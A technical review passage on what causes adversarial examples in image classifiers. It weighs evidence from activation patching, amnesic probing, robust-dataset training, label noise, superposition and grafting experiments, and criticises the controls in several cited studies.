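Even if a probe passes every control, its results don't establish whether the attacked network used the features the probe detected. An attacked dog picture may contain airplane patterns that a second network can detect, while the attacked network classifies the picture as an airplane for some other reason. To find out, an experimenter has to change the features and see whether the predicted label changes too.

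### Four claims about the adversarial label

The statement that non-robust features explain the adversarial label can mean four things:

- They correlate with the label. Attacked pictures that contain airplane patterns tend to get the label "airplane".
- They suffice for it. Adding the airplane patterns to a dog picture, and changing nothing else, makes the network answer "airplane".
- They are necessary for it. If the attack changes everything except these patterns, the network does not answer "airplane".
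- They carry the attack's effect. Most of the shift from "dog" to "airplane" passes through these patterns and not through the other changes the attack made.

An attack with random targets is effectively a randomised experiment, because chance alone decides which dog pictures get a perturbation towards "airplane". It shows that the perturbation as a whole causes the label, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one feature, because PGD alters up to 3,072 colour values at once and features that respond to the same values change together.

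*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports that successful PGD attacks raised the activations of individual units important to the new class and lowered those of units important to the true class. These measurements alone can't show whether the label changed because evidence for the true class fell or because evidence for the new class rose. Unsuccessful attacks lowered the activations of all units, which hints that losing evidence for the true class is often not enough to change the label. But the images on which attacks fail may differ in other ways from those on which they succeed.

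### Restoring and inserting activations

Activation patching separates effects that an attack produces together. The experimenter runs the network up to some layer, overwrites part of the representation, and then runs the remaining layers.

Restoring means copying the clean values of some units into the run on the attacked picture. If the output is then no longer "airplane", the attacked values of those units were necessary for that output. Inserting means copying the attacked values into the run on the clean picture. If the output becomes "airplane", those values are sufficient to produce it.

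*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide for language models, uses "necessary" and "sufficient" the other way round because it sets out to explain the clean behaviour. Restoring clean activations then shows which ones suffice to bring back the clean answer, and inserting corrupted activations shows which clean ones were necessary to keep it. A claim of necessity is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which answer it refers to.

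Take an invented network in which three units determine the lead of "airplane" over "dog":

lead = −2 + 3 · texture + 1 · shape + 0 · tint

All three units are 0 for the clean dog picture, so "dog" leads by 2 points. The attack raises texture to 1, shape to 0.5 and tint to 1, and "airplane" then leads by 1.5. Suppose every attack towards "airplane" sets tint to 1 and every other attack leaves it at 0. A probe could then predict without error, from tint alone, whether the adversarial label is "airplane".

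| Unit | Lead after restoring it in the attacked picture | Lead after inserting it into the clean picture | Share of the 3.5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | −1.5 ("dog") | 1.0 ("airplane") | 86% |
| Shape | 1.0 ("airplane") | −1.5 ("dog") | 14% |
| Tint | 1.5 ("airplane") | −2.0 ("dog") | 0% |

Tint predicts the label perfectly but has no effect on the answer. Texture is sufficient and necessary. Shape is neither, although it contributes part of the effect.

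Suppose the attack had raised shape to 2.5. Either unit would then be sufficient for the "airplane" label and neither would be necessary, because "airplane" would still lead by 0.5 after restoring texture alone and by 1 after restoring shape alone. An experimenter who restores one group of units at a time and sees no change in the label therefore cannot conclude that the group is irrelevant.

In the last layer, patching only repeats the multiplication by the output weights. It is more informative in earlier layers, where the effect on the answer is hard to calculate by hand. In any layer, the experimenter has to choose the units without looking at how far the attack moved them, or the result is circular again. The method also works for directions that are spread over many units, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats patching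 single units as a special case of this. For a direction v of length 1, inserting gives

h = h(clean) + [ ( h(attacked) − h(clean) ) · v ] v

*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) started with 25,820 altered inputs that had changed a speech classifier's answer. For each input, the researchers made seven replacements, each time copying in the clean activations at one point of the network and recomputing everything after it. Replacing a block's complete output served as a positive control. The researchers claim only that a successful replacement is enough to restore the clean answer, not that the replaced part is uniquely necessary or that the error began there.

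Patching with attacked pictures can also mislead because a mixture of clean and attacked values may be a state that the network never reaches by itself, and the output may change merely because that state is unusual. One control is to insert the values of the same units from an attack towards "ship". If the network then predicts "ship", those units carry information about the particular label. If it gives the same wrong label as before, the insertion probably just disturbed the network.

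### Erasing a direction

An experimenter can also delete a property from the representation instead of replacing values. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the representation and removed the direction it used. For a direction w of length 1, this means

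h′ = h − ( h · w ) w

They then trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the procedure until no classifier did better than always predicting the most common value. Afterwards they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Always naming the most common value | Word prediction, intact | After erasure | After random erasure |
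|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.34% | 31.76% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 58.51% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe could detect phrase boundaries in BERT quite well, yet erasing them did not hurt word prediction when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. In that setting, phrase boundaries are a real counterpart of the tint unit. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions.

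Erasure can also remove too much information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original method and two that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average representation of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell gives the word-prediction score after targeted erasure, then after random erasure of the same size. The intact model scored 94.12%.

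| Erased property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 classes) | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.60 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

For grammatical roles, the original method applied 779 projections to a representation of only 768 numbers, so hardly anything was left. Random erasure did even more damage than targeted erasure, so the drop in accuracy to 8.74% is no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles. With the other two methods, random erasure barely lowered accuracy, while targeted erasure lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A drop in accuracy after targeted erasure therefore has to be compared with the drop after random erasure before it can be interpreted.

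For attacked pictures, the main difficulty is choosing which direction to erase. The direction has to come from clean pictures. Erasing the adversarial label from the attacked network's last layer would not show which features the attack had used, because the output layer computes its answer from that information and the attack would fail in any case. The direction could instead be the average difference between airplanes and other classes within units that an earlier test had classed as non-robust. The experimenter would erase it during the attacked run and count how many "airplane" answers disappear, compared with erasing random directions and directions from robust units. The experimenter should also test the altered network on photographs of real airplanes. If it no longer recognises them, the erasure has removed information about airplanes in general and not only the fragile patterns.

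*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that amnesic probing assumes the erasure procedure removes one property without affecting others. This assumption is doubtful here if robust and non-robust features are entangled, as Springer and colleagues found.

Researchers have also applied other causal methods to adversarial examples, but with a different aim. In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) adapted instrumental-variable regression, which estimates causal effects despite unknown confounders, and applied it to adversarially trained networks. The features they estimated to be causal were highly related to the correct prediction. This may help explain why such a network still classifies some attacked pictures correctly, but it does not show which features produce the wrong label in an ordinary network.

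### The robust dataset

Instead of changing a trained network, one can remove the suspected cause from its training data. Ilyas and colleagues tried this in 2019. They applied their matching method to an adversarially trained network, whose representation g should contain mostly robust features, and altered an unrelated picture x′ until it resembled a training picture x in that representation:

min over x′ of ‖ g(x) − g(x′) ‖₂

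The new picture gets the label of x and should share x's robust features, while any non-robust features left over from the starting picture are unrelated to that label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted some attacks. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence that non-robust features, rather than ordinary training itself, cause the vulnerability.

This is a test of necessity, and the conclusion depends on how robust the new network is. Li and colleagues measured this with AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone. At an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, their best network of this kind kept 17.63% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD but only 3.52% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network kept 0.00%. Li and colleagues suspect that the robust dataset produces networks with misleading gradients, which cause PGD to miss errors. Training on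 robust data helped even less for methods that learn without labels. Under AutoAttack, a network trained by contrastive learning kept 0.23% accuracy with the robust set and 0.22% with the original pictures.

Li and colleagues conclude that robust features alone do not make a network robust, and that some of the vulnerability must come from the model rather than the data. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a similar gap, but explained it differently. Their figures come from 100 steps of targeted PGD on CIFAR-10.

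| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

At 3/255, a network trained on the robust dataset seems to get about half the protection that adversarial training gives. That is probably an overestimate, since AutoAttack removed most of the robustness in the earlier study. At 8/255, the network has no robustness left even under PGD and does no better than one trained on the non-robust dataset.

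Blind spots of individual networks can account for only a minority of the gap between the robust-dataset network and adversarial training. Attacks that exploit such blind spots, called adversarial bugs, should rarely affect other networks trained in the same way. By the ensemble score, only 6.4% of the successful attacks at 8/255 were bugs. The share was 27.8% at 3/255, where the attack changed the network's label for about 42% of all test pictures. Bugs therefore made up about 12% of all pictures at 3/255, while the gap to adversarial training is 41 points.

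Crawford and colleagues therefore argue that non-robust features re-emerged. To check this, they built a second robust dataset, using the network trained on the first one in place of the adversarially trained network. If that network had relied on robust features, the new pictures should have looked like the pictures whose labels they shared. Instead they looked like the pictures the search had started from, much as in the non-robust dataset. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, since an ordinarily trained network can learn the fragile parts of a robust feature.

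This explanation is more convincing than the idea that the robust dataset merely leaves bugs undefended, but the evidence has gaps. If the ensemble's members learned from the same artificial pictures as the attacked network, they could share flaws caused by how those pictures were made, and the score would count these flaws as features. The team also judged the second dataset by eye. A better test would be to show its pictures to ordinary and adversarially trained networks and count how often each gives the intended label.

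The intervention also could not succeed in principle. As Nakkiran pointed out, every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data, so no choice of training pictures can remove the twin without also removing the robust feature. What a network learns then depends on its architecture and training, which is close to Crawford and colleagues' conclusion. The failure of the robust dataset is weak evidence against the 2019 theory, because the suspected cause was probably present throughout. For the same reason, the partial success of 2019 does not show that non-robust features are necessary for vulnerability.

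### Vulnerability from wrong labels

Nakkiran designed his black and white squares to contain no non-robust features, so they avoid this difficulty, at least if one defines features by the data alone. Even so, an ordinary network that had fitted the wrong labels in the training set failed after changes of only 0.01 per value.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. White squares have values of 1 and black squares have values of −1, plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, so any two white squares differ by at most 0.2 in each value. Some white training squares are mislabeled "black". A network that fits even one of these labels classifies that square as black, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can turn any white square into that one. Any such network is therefore vulnerable to changes of 0.2, whatever features it uses.

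The arithmetic does not explain why 0.01 was enough. Nakkiran's explanation is that the network's output has to change very steeply to fit the wrong labels, which makes the network fragile elsewhere too. He notes that the example needs both the pixel noise and the wrong labels. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical, and no network could give them different labels.

The squares cannot show what determines the adversarial label, because with two classes the wrong label is always the other one. They also do not show how much of the vulnerability on photographs comes from fitting odd training examples. Engstrom and colleagues reply with a modest version of their claim, that useful non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, so fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples.

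### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause in superposition, in which features interfere because their directions overlap. Suppose the "airplane" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 40 unrelated features. Raising one of these features by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the airplane reading, which is too small to matter, but raising all 40 adds 0.4. An attacker can activate that many features together, which ordinary pictures rarely do.

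They tested the idea in small networks that squeeze 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = W x,  x′ = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )

ReLU sets negative values to zero. To measure superposition, they used the number of features per dimension, which is the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. A feature that the network has learned has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum roughly counts the learned features, and a value above 1 means that features share space. (The paper's formula has the 100 features as the divisor, but the measure could then hardly exceed 1.)

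One intervention changed the amount of superposition by varying how often each input feature was present. Rare features seldom interfere with one another, so the network can store more of them. Across 30 networks, with features present between 10% and 100% of the time, superposition and vulnerability generally rose together. Vulnerability here means the reconstruction error under an attack of 10% of the average input length, compared with a network without superposition. The reverse intervention, adversarial training, made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

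The experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation, but neither intervention changes superposition alone. Making features rarer also changes the inputs. A network with 20 units cannot store more than 20 features without overlap, so the attacker gets more features to exploit as the overlap grows. Giving the network 100 units while keeping the inputs the same would help separate the number of features from the overlap. Adversarial training alters all the weights and could lower both vulnerability and superposition without either causing the other. The adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount.

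The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a layer can leave a classifier's decisions unchanged while quadrupling the measured number of features per dimension, so the measure cannot simply be carried over to an image classifier. This is not a problem in the toy networks, because they use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, and changing the scale would spoil the reconstruction.

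Gorton and Lewis could neither set the amount of superposition in ResNet18 nor measure it directly, so they compared networks with different amounts of adversarial training and used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active directions, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the 2019 theory also explains the result if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, because the autoencoder then has fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not they overlapped.

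In the last of the four stages of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active directions from 126 in clean pictures to 351 in attacked ones, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. An attack with a single gradient step raised it only to 128. An autoencoder trained on normal activations might also need more directions because the attacked activations are unusual.

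Superposition also predicts the retraining result, which is the main evidence for the 2019 theory. According to Gorton and Lewis, a perturbation towards "airplane" combines useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network trained on such perturbations can learn something that helps on clean pictures. They state this in one line of a table and do not derive how accurate the new network should be. Still, if both accounts predict above-chance accuracy, the retraining scores cannot show which is correct.

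Distinguishing the two accounts requires identifying the features that the perturbation activates. If the 2019 theory is right, those features should respond to airplanes in clean photographs. If the attack works mainly through interference, many of them should respond to things unrelated to airplanes, and the attack should weaken when the experimenter reduces their overlap with "airplane" without changing anything else.

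This weakens the case for calling adversarial examples features outright. That case rests mainly on the retraining result, which is hard to explain if attacks exploit only random flaws, and on the extra loss term that Nakkiran needed to produce attacks that don't transfer between models and don't help a new model generalize when it trains on them. The argument is that if bugs appear only when an attack is designed to find them, ordinary attacks must mostly use features. But superposition would make adversarial examples common, and even transferable, even if they were only a side effect of how the network compresses its features. Ordinary PGD also finds bugs at small perturbation limits, where Crawford and colleagues classed half of the successful attacks as bugs.

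Evidence from network shapes is also ambiguous. Deep, narrow networks have been more robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size and accuracy. This counts against superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability if narrow layers have to crowd their features more, but not if the features can spread over more layers, so that the total crowding stays about the same.

### Misleading features in unattacked pictures

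Most of these interventions concern attacks or training, but in *Natural Jammers*, Zhang and colleagues looked for causal effects of non-robust features in unattacked pictures. Filtering out fine detail let an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classify 31.8% of the 2,140 ImageNet pictures that only an adversarially trained one had got right. The same filter lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on pictures that both had got right.

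To test whether the fine detail was misleading by itself, the researchers combined the fine detail of a misclassified picture with the coarse structure of a picture that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave this hybrid the misclassified picture's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they recombined a misclassified picture's fine detail with its own coarse structure, the picture kept its wrong label in 99.9% of cases. They conclude that fine detail misleads only when it lines up with the structure of its own picture.

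The grafting experiment shows that the fine detail does not suffice for the wrong label on a new picture. The test was hard to pass because the coarse structure came from pictures that the network had classified correctly, and it usually recognises such pictures from coarse structure alone. The 0.17% transfer rate is close to the 0.1% expected from naming one of 1,000 classes at random. However, the experiment lacks a comparison with fine detail from correctly classified pictures. If the labels of those pictures transferred just as rarely, the failure would reflect grafting in general rather than misleading features. The 99.9% does not provide this comparison, because recombining both parts of one picture returns the original.

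The filter experiment comes closer to testing necessity, but the filter removes all fine detail, including sharp edges that belong to robust features. The network also still misclassified about two-thirds of the pictures after filtering. The filter may have damaged some of these pictures, or coarse features may have misled the network in the first place.

Zhang and colleagues then cropped 2% from the edges and enlarged the pictures to their original size. Of the 2,140 pictures, 738 (about a third) left the group and 873 others joined it, so its size changed little. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as non-robustness moving from one picture to another. But a picture can also leave the group because the adversarially trained network starts to get it wrong, even if the ordinary network still gets it wrong too.

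Any two imperfect classifiers would disagree on some pictures, and these tend to lie near a decision boundary, where small changes can flip the answer. The missing baseline is a pair of ordinary networks trained from different random starts. One would collect the pictures that only the second network gets right, then filter, graft and crop them in the same way. If filtering also corrected the first network's answer on a third of these pictures, the 31.8% would be no evidence that non-robust features had caused the original errors.
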